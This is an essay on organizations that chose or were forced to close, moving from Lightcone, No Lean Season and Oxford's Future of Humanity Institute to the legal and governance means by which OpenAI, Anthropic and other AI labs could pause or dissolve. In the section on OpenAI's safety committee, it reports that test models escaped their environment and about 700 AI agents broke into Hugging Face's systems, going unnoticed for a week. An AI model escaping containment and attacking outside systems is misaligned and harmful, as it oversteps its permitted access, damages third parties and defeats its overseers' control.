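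Informed people disagreed widely in their replies to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. One reader praised the team for changing course, which is hard for most organizations. A researcher who had used the offices estimated that being around others in the field had more than tripled how fast they learned. Habryka had complained that many safety researchers were mainly trying to make the subject look respectable. A DeepMind researcher agreed that some of his own work had that aim, defended it as worthwhile, and listed a good deal of technical research his colleagues were also doing.

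Another reader, who had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80 percent to between 1 and 10 percent, concluded that Habryka and Pace had done far more good than they realized. The value of the offices depended on how dangerous AI was and whether the field was reducing that danger, and nobody could measure either in 2023. Waiting for agreement would have meant keeping the offices open indefinitely.

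Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 other users, gave everyone about eight weeks' notice, and offered to introduce people to the landlord if they wanted to rent their rooms directly. One commenter understood that within a few weeks the resident groups had raised money for a new office from the same funders that supported Lightcone.

If that is right, closing the offices freed Lightcone's staff from supporting work they doubted but did little to stop that work. Closing prevents less harm (*H* in the formula *w × H > B*) when someone else is ready to provide the same thing. It did save the team time, and publishing the reasons may have influenced others in the field, though nobody can estimate how much.

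Lightcone kept running LessWrong and turned a Berkeley hotel into a venue called Lighthaven. When a reader asked in 2025 how Lighthaven differed from the offices Lightcone had come to regret, the team replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, mainly hosts events, and gives long-term space to perhaps 10 to 20 people instead of more than 100. Habryka and Pace had stopped one activity but kept their organization and their jobs, which is much easier than dissolving the organization.

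### A migration program that stopped working at scale

Evidence Action, a charity that tests and expands anti-poverty programs, had much better data than Lightcone when it ended No Lean Season in 2019. The program offered small, interest-free loans to poor farm workers in northern Bangladesh so they could travel for work during the months when food and jobs are scarce at home.

In the original trial, the share of households sending someone away to work rose from 36 to 58 percent, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*. Spending by the households that did so rose by 30 to 35 percent, and each person ate the equivalent of an extra meal a day. A trial in 2013 failed, possibly because of political violence that year, but another in 2014 succeeded. In November 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, put No Lean Season on its short list of top charities.

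By then Evidence Action had begun a much larger test. It offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017, up from 16,268 the year before, and widened eligibility from 49 to 77 percent of households. Researchers from several universities studied the expansion in a randomized controlled trial and found no evidence that the loans had increased migration, and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status*.

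The trial could not show why. Severe flooding may have made 2017 a bad year, or the program may never have been able to work at that size. The researchers thought recruiters had most likely approached the wrong people. The Economist's *More is less* reported that many recruiters seemed to have a target of 450 migrants each. The easiest way to reach it was to sign up men who would have gone anyway.

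GiveWell halved its estimate of what the program achieved per dollar and removed it from the list. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the program in November 2018. The program still had more than two years' funding, so Evidence Action changed the design and began another large trial.

In February 2019, Evidence Action heard allegations that the Bangladeshi organization running its No Lean Season program had tried to bribe officials for permission to operate. Investigators could not confirm a bribe, partly because the local organization gave them limited cooperation. Evidence Action had by then ended the partnership. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, the charity estimated that finding a new partner and rebuilding could take one to two years, and decided that its money and managers would do more good elsewhere. It said it was not claiming that migration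 subsidies fail.

Safety may have mattered as well. In January 2019 a truck fell onto a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five of the dead came from households in the program, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17, although the program's rules barred anyone under 18. Evidence Action said the accident did not drive its decision. But one of its funders, the Global Innovation Fund, suspended payments after learning of the deaths and the alleged impropriety, so the charity faced some outside pressure when it decided.

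The disappointing trial was therefore only part of the reason for the closure. It made the program less worth rescuing when a second problem appeared. Evidence Action ended the program before it had the results of the new trial, which it paid to finish so that others could use them. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) later estimated that the loan offer raised migration by 12 percentage points at scale, compared with 25 to 40 in the pilots. The program had probably been doing some good, though much less than its supporters had hoped.

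The decision may still have been right, because Evidence Action was comparing the program with its other uses for the money. A charity with several programs can end one because another is better, without proving that the first is useless. Evidence Action's managers had also placed No Lean Season among experimental programs, some of which they expected to fail, so ending it did not discredit them. An organization with a single program has nowhere to move its staff, and its managers have more reason to dispute a bad result.

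### The Full Frame Initiative's planned exit

The Full Frame Initiative was an American charity that advised public agencies and nonprofits on how to organize their services around people's overall well-being. It had to close entirely in June 2025, after 16 years, although its work was still in demand. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* (2025) reported that the charity had $1.6 million when its leaders began considering their options in 2024.

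"Flush" overstates how well off the charity was. Its yearly budget had fallen from more than $4 million to $3 million, and even at the lower figure its reserves would have covered little more than six months. Donations normally paid for about 80 percent of the budget, and they had dropped for two years running. One of the three senior managers had also left at short notice.

The founder, Katya Fels Smyth, most feared that the charity would collapse suddenly and leave its clients without help. She could have kept it open with fewer staff while spending most of her time raising money. She and the board looked for a merger partner but found no good match, and in October 2024 the board voted to dissolve the charity. The board's chair, Miki Akimoto, said the directors owed a duty to the mission as well as to the organization.

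The charity was able to close well because it acted while it still had money. Smyth asked its major donors to fund the closure and raised just over $1 million, including $800,000 from one family. She kept all 11 employees until late spring and gave them severance pay. The charity put more of its research and materials online for free than it had while it was open, and arranged to keep its website running for at least eight more years.

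It also gave small payments to 19 longtime collaborators, known as stewards, who agreed to promote its approach for at least 18 months. About 100 other people agreed to help without pay. Akimoto, now a steward herself, called the arrangement unproven. Volunteers who meet once a month cannot replace 11 employees, and it will be hard to judge how well the arrangement works until the 18 months are over.

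Smyth never concluded that the charity's work was harmful, and she wished it had not needed to close. Her case is closer to that of the Paul Rapoport Foundation, where a shortage of money limited the options but still left a choice. Still, she had come to believe that "mission and organization are not the same thing," a view that would help in any voluntary closure.

### The institute that Oxford closed

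The Future of Humanity Institute did not choose to close. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005 to study threats to human survival and other questions about the long-term future, and it helped establish AI safety as an academic subject. In 2020 the university's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

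In a final report, the institute partly blamed itself, describing misunderstandings with the rest of the university, whose habits of thinking and communicating were very different from its own. Its members were not free to decide whether to close, though that explanation alone might suggest they chose to because they could not do their work properly inside a university. A unit of a university has no separate board that can refuse to close it, and this university also controlled the institute's hiring and fundraising for its last four years.

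Oxford abolished the institute, so its closure does not meet the definition of self-dissolution. Its researchers still believed in the work, and several continued it elsewhere.

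## What AI labs' governing documents say about stopping

The researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had no legal say in whether it closed. An AI company's certificate of incorporation, share terms and contracts show who has that say. These documents could also require the company to close, or to pause some of its work, when a specified event occurs. Many promises AI companies make are weaker because they only state what the leaders intend to do, and nobody can enforce them.

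Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule requiring it to close. OpenAI has promised to stop competing in one situation, and its nonprofit foundation has a committee that can halt releases. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Trustees who own no stock in Anthropic can appoint most of its board.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

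In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It feared that developers would race to build AGI without time for precautions, so in the stop-and-assist clause it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

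Unlike the Jacobs Family Foundation's trigger, OpenAI's depends on a forecast about a technology whose definition is open to dispute. The charter doesn't say who should make the forecast, so OpenAI's own leaders would have to make it. They would also have to vouch for a competitor's values and caution. The most obvious such competitor is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020.

The words "before we do" narrow the clause further. Suppose OpenAI's leaders gave Anthropic a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and themselves 65 percent. Anthropic would meet the sample test of a better-than-even chance, but OpenAI's leaders could say they expected to get there first. In a close race every lab can reasonably hope to win, so the clause is least likely to apply in the kind of race that worried OpenAI in 2018.

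OpenAI never defined "assist" either. It could mean lending researchers, sharing computing power or handing over unpublished research. The clause does not require OpenAI to close, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could keep selling its existing products while assisting the other project. That project would have to accept the help, and an agreement between two of the largest companies in a market to stop competing might violate antitrust law.

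Directors who wanted OpenAI to stop would have a good argument from its charter that they were serving its purpose. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. But directors who preferred to continue could cite OpenAI's claim in the same charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over the outcome.

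### Whether anyone could enforce the clause

For seven years OpenAI's charter was only a statement of intent. Its standing improved in October 2025, when the California Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The agreement requires the new public benefit corporation to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

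The attorney general would therefore have a clear case if OpenAI took the charter down, but a weaker one if OpenAI left it up and ignored the clause. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had fought the original plan, is more generous, saying that OpenAI had recommitted itself to the clause. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got." But the coalition concluded that the clause would be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

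There may be another way to enforce the stop-and-assist clause. When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, the agreement requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", so an attorney general could argue that whether to honor it is one of those issues. That argument is untested, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". A rival lab that wanted OpenAI's help would probably have no right to sue for it.

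OpenAI has since given the clause little prominence. In April 2026 it published a new set of principles that leave the clause out. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by "five core principles", starting with democratization. The charter page still carried the clause in August. The omission is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders no longer treat stop-and-assist as part of their plans, though a company can have two lists of principles without breaking its agreement.

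The agreement also requires the company to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) expected the first report soon and asked OpenAI to use it to confirm the commitment and explain how the company had prepared to carry it out. OpenAI does not seem to have published the report by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. Until OpenAI answers, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at the company is assigned to watch for the trigger.

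### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting the release of a model. The committee can do this even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security.

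Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had made two formal requests to delay models, and that its questions had caused delays on other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. It is hard to judge how much these delays protected anyone because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long.

A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

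The committee's brief covers the development of models as well as their release, so it may have the power to stop a test or a training run. The contract that would settle this is not public. It is also not known whether OpenAI had told the committee that its agents had been getting out of their test environments since May. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that it has its own staff. Without staff, it would depend on the company to tell it when something might need to be stopped.

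Most members of the committee's parent board also have divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, reports that nine of the 11 foundation directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second independent member. The foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favor speed.

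The foundation lost a broader power in the restructuring, which was to keep AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's inventions excluded them. The foundation now has to rely on the committee and on its right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

### Promises to pause

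OpenAI also made a voluntary commitment to pause in its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. It committed to stop developing any model that reached a "critical" level of ability in biological and chemical research, hacking or AI research. OpenAI planned to add suitable safeguards to the framework before any model reached that level.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI judged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, for which the company had not yet written safeguards. It paused some training and testing, promised to update the framework, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. It has since released Astra. The episode shows that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work for weeks, and that it decides for itself when to resume.

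In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with safety laws in California and Europe. OpenAI can face penalties in California for violating it. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found that the newer one omits the promise to stop development. OpenAI's strongest commitment to pause is therefore in the older document, which it can disregard with less risk of penalties.

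Anthropic's equivalent is the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. People compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them.

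In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and everyone would be less safe.

Critics object that this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. A promise that lapses under competition gives people no protection in a race, when they most need it. Some had also relied on the promise. One longtime critic recalled that employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast." In November 2026 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organizers cited the February decision as one reason.

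Anthropic's argument may still be correct. If its leaders sincerely believed that pausing alone would make a catastrophe more likely, keeping the promise would have meant acting against the company's purpose, and withdrawing it openly was more honest than waiting and breaking it. But Anthropic also had far more to lose by then than when it made the promise, when it was worth about $4 billion. Its share offering in November 2026 implied a value of roughly $1.4 trillion, based on a block of 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, that would have cost $83 each. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic acted on sincere belief or financial interest, because either could have led to the same decision.

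Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the documents for Anthropic's offering that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Pausing alone would therefore interrupt the work that Anthropic thinks its survival depends on.

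### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's legal purpose is harder to reconcile with stopping than OpenAI's. OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, repeats its commitment to the responsible development of advanced AI. A director who wanted to stop would have to base the argument on the word "responsible", and another could reply that a company that develops nothing is not carrying out its purpose.

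OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety issues, whereas Anthropic's must balance those interests against the company's purpose. This balancing gives Anthropic's directors a lot of freedom, and the filing warns investors that the company may make decisions that hurt its finances even in the long term. The warning would make it harder for investors to complain later that a pause surprised them, but it does not require anyone to order one.

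In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) divided its idea of success into five "pillars", including solving the technical problems of AI safety and spreading the benefits of AI to everyone. All five are goals to work toward, and none describes a result so bad that the company should give up.

The power to make such a decision is divided among holders of five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial rights |
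|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote a share, up to 49.9 percent of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
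| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are its mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who may put the company's purpose before profit. The trust has five seats, four of them filled in October 2026, and the trustees elect their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the trustees own none of its stock and are independent of its managers and investors.

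According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. It would normally do so through the board, where it fills four of the seven seats. A pause in training is a business decision that needs no stockholder vote, so four directors could order one. This is the closest Anthropic's documents come to giving people with no financial stake the power to make the company stop.

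The trust has weak points. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in October, and before the offering the chief executive could break a tied vote. With the seat empty, the trust's three directors could therefore have tied with the other three and lost.

The trust's independence also has a limit. In early October, loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that let other stockholders override the trust, but suspected that the trust's own agreement, then secret, allowed it. Anthropic published that agreement with its filing, and Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This gives employees a say, although *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an employee who leaves for a competitor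 loses the voting stock. On Mowshowitz's reading, a trust that ordered a long pause would need the support of the founders or the employees.

### Whose agreement Anthropic would need to dissolve

Anthropic completed its share offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), so the new voting rules now apply. To dissolve, it would need approval from a majority of its whole board and then from holders of a majority of its voting stock, like any Delaware company with stockholders. Lawyers usually count empty seats as part of the whole board, so with seven seats the board's resolution needs four votes.

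The trust's four directors could pass it alone if all their seats were filled. If one seat was vacant, they would need the vote of one of the other three directors. Those three are the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board; and a director elected by the holders of Class F and Class A shares. That last director had not been named in September, when Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, described the plan.

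The founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of the stockholder vote, enough to pass or block the resolution however the other stockholders vote. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, so four of them can determine the result of that vote.

Those four could include both Amodeis, who also have two of the four votes needed on the board. In principle, then, six people (four founders and two other directors) could dissolve Anthropic. At least one of the two other directors would have to be the trust's, and the trust could try to replace that director before the vote. The trust cannot dissolve the company without the founders, who can keep it in existence even if the trust's directors stop the work, and wait for a different board.

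*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public investors would then decide the outcome, but dissolution would need more than a bare majority of the Class A votes cast, because Delaware counts unvoted stock as a no vote. Suppose holders of 80 percent of Class A vote, and 60 percent of them favor dissolution. Their votes come to 49.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 24 percent of the total, and the founders' share adds 50.1 × 0.6, or about 30 percent, so the resolution passes with 54 percent. If only 55 percent of those voting are in favor, it gets 49.5 percent and fails.

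The founders can close Anthropic over investors' objections only while the founders' share exists. That share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, dissolving Anthropic would take the consent of ordinary investors, who bought its stock in the hope of profit.

A separate class vote could change these answers. Delaware law does not require one for a dissolution, but a company can add one in its certificate. Anthropic's summary of its share classes lists none. The trust has no vote on general stockholder matters, and Class N holders vote only where the law requires it. Class E's terms need checking, because employees vote on "certain limited matters". If those include dissolution, employees could be able to block a dissolution that would end their jobs.

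Amazon and Google's Class N stock gives them no vote, but suppliers like them would still have strong leverage as creditors, who are paid before stockholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Broadcom alone has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of rent for its chips. Anthropic could presumably renegotiate or sell some of these contracts, since other companies want the chips, but it would need its suppliers' cooperation to shut down in an orderly way.

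The founders would also have a financial stake in the vote. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave about $4 billion. The trustees, who would lose nothing, have no vote at this stage.

OpenAI's investors have more power to prevent a dissolution. Its foundation owned about 26 percent of the company's common equity after the restructuring. If votes on dissolution follow shareholdings, the foundation would need the holders of roughly another 24 percent to agree. Stockholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, which gives directors a reason to hesitate before closing the company. Employees can resist too. OpenAI's previous board reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 after nearly all the staff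 threatened to leave, as Fortune (2026) recounts.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The other large American developers have nothing comparable to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of corporate structure at three of the labs, quotes Google DeepMind's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". But DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, could close it as Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute. DeepMind's leaders could recommend closing it, or resign, but they could not make the decision themselves.

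Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It gave up that status in 2024 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. Meta is an ordinary company in which Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. In a 2025 safety framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model it judged to pose a critical risk, a voluntary commitment to pause like OpenAI's. Musk and Zuckerberg could each halt their company's AI work almost as quickly as Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, and nobody else at either company could order a halt over their objection.

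## Whether an AI lab could carry out its own closure

Directors with the legal power to close a company may find that its staff, investors and business partners can undo the decision. OpenAI's board met such resistance in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. The board did not vote to close OpenAI, and it appointed two interim chief executives in turn to keep the company running. Still, this is the closest a leading AI lab has come to testing whether it could close, because the directors kept to their decision for days after executives told them it would destroy the company.

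Many of the details come from sworn testimony in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. He accused Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Lawyers questioned some witnesses before the trial began in April 2026.

### Five days in November 2023

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a company that employed the staff and had outside investors. Three of the six directors were insiders: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist. Investors could not remove any of the directors, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

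Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam". At the outside directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted he had not checked some of her accounts with the people involved.

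Toner told the court that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor, not any one act, led to Altman's dismissal (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Murati complained in her testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman testified that he was trustworthy and called his removal an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz, 2026). Some directors reportedly also worried that he was releasing products too quickly, but the board never announced that OpenAI's technology was too dangerous to build.

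On Friday, November 17, all the directors except Brockman joined a video call at noon and told Altman he was fired. The board made Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49 percent of the company, had only a few minutes' notice of the firing.

Executives then told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. The strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the directors could not have a duty to let the company die. One director reportedly replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission." Sutskever remembered Toner saying something similar, but more directly. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which this would be true, but that it definitely wasn't true then. The director was right in principle, but a dispute over Altman's candor gave employees little reason to believe that OpenAI was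 in such circumstances.

That weekend, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and testified that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied bringing about the call with Anthropic and disputed Sutskever's memory of the other directors' views. The merger would have had some of the effect of the stop-and-assist clause, although the dispute was about Altman, not a rival's progress toward AGI.

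On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. It told employees that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

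Murati and Sutskever both signed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The board gave in on Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo left.

Microsoft's offer let employees leave OpenAI and keep the same colleagues and much the same work. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with an almost empty organization while Microsoft continued the research without a nonprofit board. Even employees who shared the directors' worries could therefore think that losing OpenAI would prevent little harm. For them, *H* in the formula *w × H > B* was small, however large *w* was.

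The board also handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. A board that published a serious safety finding might keep more of its staff, but rivals would still be ready to hire anyone who left.

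### Ben & Jerry's and the power of mission guardians

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream company and argues that mission guardians can do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and no bonus scheme can reward them for something as open-ended as benefiting humanity. They may therefore harm investors and set back their own cause.

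When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board with nine independent directors who would choose their own replacements. The independent directors looked after the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their conflicts private. In 2008, by the directors' account, their objections persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

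In July 2021, the board of Ben & Jerry's decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in what the company called the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also reported disappointing results. In June 2022, Unilever reversed the board's decision by giving the licensee the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he wished.

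Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company in 2025. The new parent imposed a term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same two failures at OpenAI. The directors put the investors' money at risk, yet Altman stayed, while most of the directors and some safety-minded researchers left. But two cases are weak support for a general warning, and the reasons people left are uncertain. Sutskever, for instance, testified that he resigned in 2024 because he had a new research vision that suited a new company. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

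The two boards also failed for different reasons. The directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked control of the business, so Unilever could transfer the rights they wanted to withhold. OpenAI's directors controlled the business but could not make its employees stay. More legal power would have helped the first board but not the second.

Other critics expect guardians to do too little, because a company that needs investors' money and powerful partners, and pays its employees in stock, will constantly press them to favor profit. The law scholar Roberto Tallarita, quoted by Fried and Reiter, wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". OpenAI's next few years give this view some support. In December 2024 the company proposed that its nonprofit give up control, and SoftBank, a large investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on investors'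 profits. The nonprofit kept control after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened.

Both criticisms describe part of what happened in 2023, when the directors first defied their investors and then gave way. A board may fail to close a lab because it always yields or because it resists and loses. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's trust agreement as also allowing the founders and employees to overrule the guardians. Fried and Reiter, who wrote before Anthropic published that agreement, call this power a "kill switch" and say a supermajority of stockholders holds it.

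### Closing a lab as a warning

Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two labs have guardians, other companies will take the profitable work that those guardians turn down. In 2026 some people who fear AI argued the opposite, that a leading lab should close because its rivals and governments would notice. The lab would announce that AI could end the human race, that nobody knows how to make AI safe, and that the lab refuses to be responsible for building it.

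Supporters of a lab closing itself think it would make politicians take the danger more seriously than another open letter would, and show other labs that somebody was willing to stop first. They don't expect one closure to stop the race. Several labs have said they would like to be more careful but cannot while others rush ahead, and a closure would at least test whether they meant it.

Skeptics reply that people might explain the closure in other ways, deciding that the lab was losing the race or that its business had never made sense. A competitor could even use the closure as an advertisement, claiming that AI had become astonishingly powerful and that only the competitor knew how to control it.

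How much a closure tells outsiders depends on how likely the lab was to close anyway. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs,

*odds of danger after the closure = odds before × P(close | danger) ÷ P(close | no danger)*

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is severe, which is odds of 1 to 4. A thriving lab might have a 10 percent chance of closing if the danger is severe and a 1 percent chance if it isn't. Its closure would multiply the odds by 10, raising the official's estimate to about 71 percent. A struggling lab might have a 30 percent chance of closing if the danger is severe and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, so its closure would raise the estimate only to about 27 percent. This invented example illustrates why closure would be most persuasive from a lab with a great deal to lose.

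Closing a lab could do harm even if it served as a persuasive warning. Researchers could join less careful companies, and the lab would stop doing safety work on its own models. Rivals might buy its chips or obtain its model weights, the numbers learned in training that allow anyone with enough computing power to run the model. The US government might also demand the weights, chips and research for national security, which would leave the technology in use under different control. Supporters disagree about how likely this is, and some doubt that a government agency could build AI as well as the labs do.

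One reply is that a lab could spend all its remaining money on safety research and on getting other labs to cooperate. Much of this research can use existing models, and other companies might share their newest ones. Another reply is that researchers matter more than model weights. If many of them refused to build more capable models anywhere, the field would slow even if competitors acquired the lab's equipment. OpenAI's staff acted together in 2023, but they did so to keep their work going.

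The disagreement can be written as a rough calculation. Let *r* be the danger the lab adds by continuing, *s* the share of it that rivals would replace, *q* the chance that closing causes an industry-wide slowdown, *S* the danger such a slowdown would remove, and *L* the danger added by losing the lab's safety work. Closing helps if

*r × (1 − s) + q × S > L*

Suppose the lab adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and rivals would add back 90 percent of that if it closed. Closing then directly removes 0.2 points. If closing could also cause a slowdown that removes 5 points, but losing the lab's safety work would add 1, closing reduces risk overall only if the chance of a slowdown is more than 16 percent. If the safety work achieves almost nothing, closing reduces risk even without a slowdown. Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities, and the lab's leaders have strong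 reasons to overestimate how much risk losing its safety work would add.

### Slowing down instead of closing

A lab could also halt frontier training, the training of models more capable than any it already has, and keep selling its existing models. It would still have revenue to pay its creditors and safety researchers, and it would not need a stockholder vote. Its revenue would fall as rivals released better models, but not all at once. If revenue started at $50 billion a year and fell steadily by half each year, the lab would still take in about $72 billion in total, before the cost of running the models. But a halt is easy to reverse, so it would reassure outsiders less than a closure.

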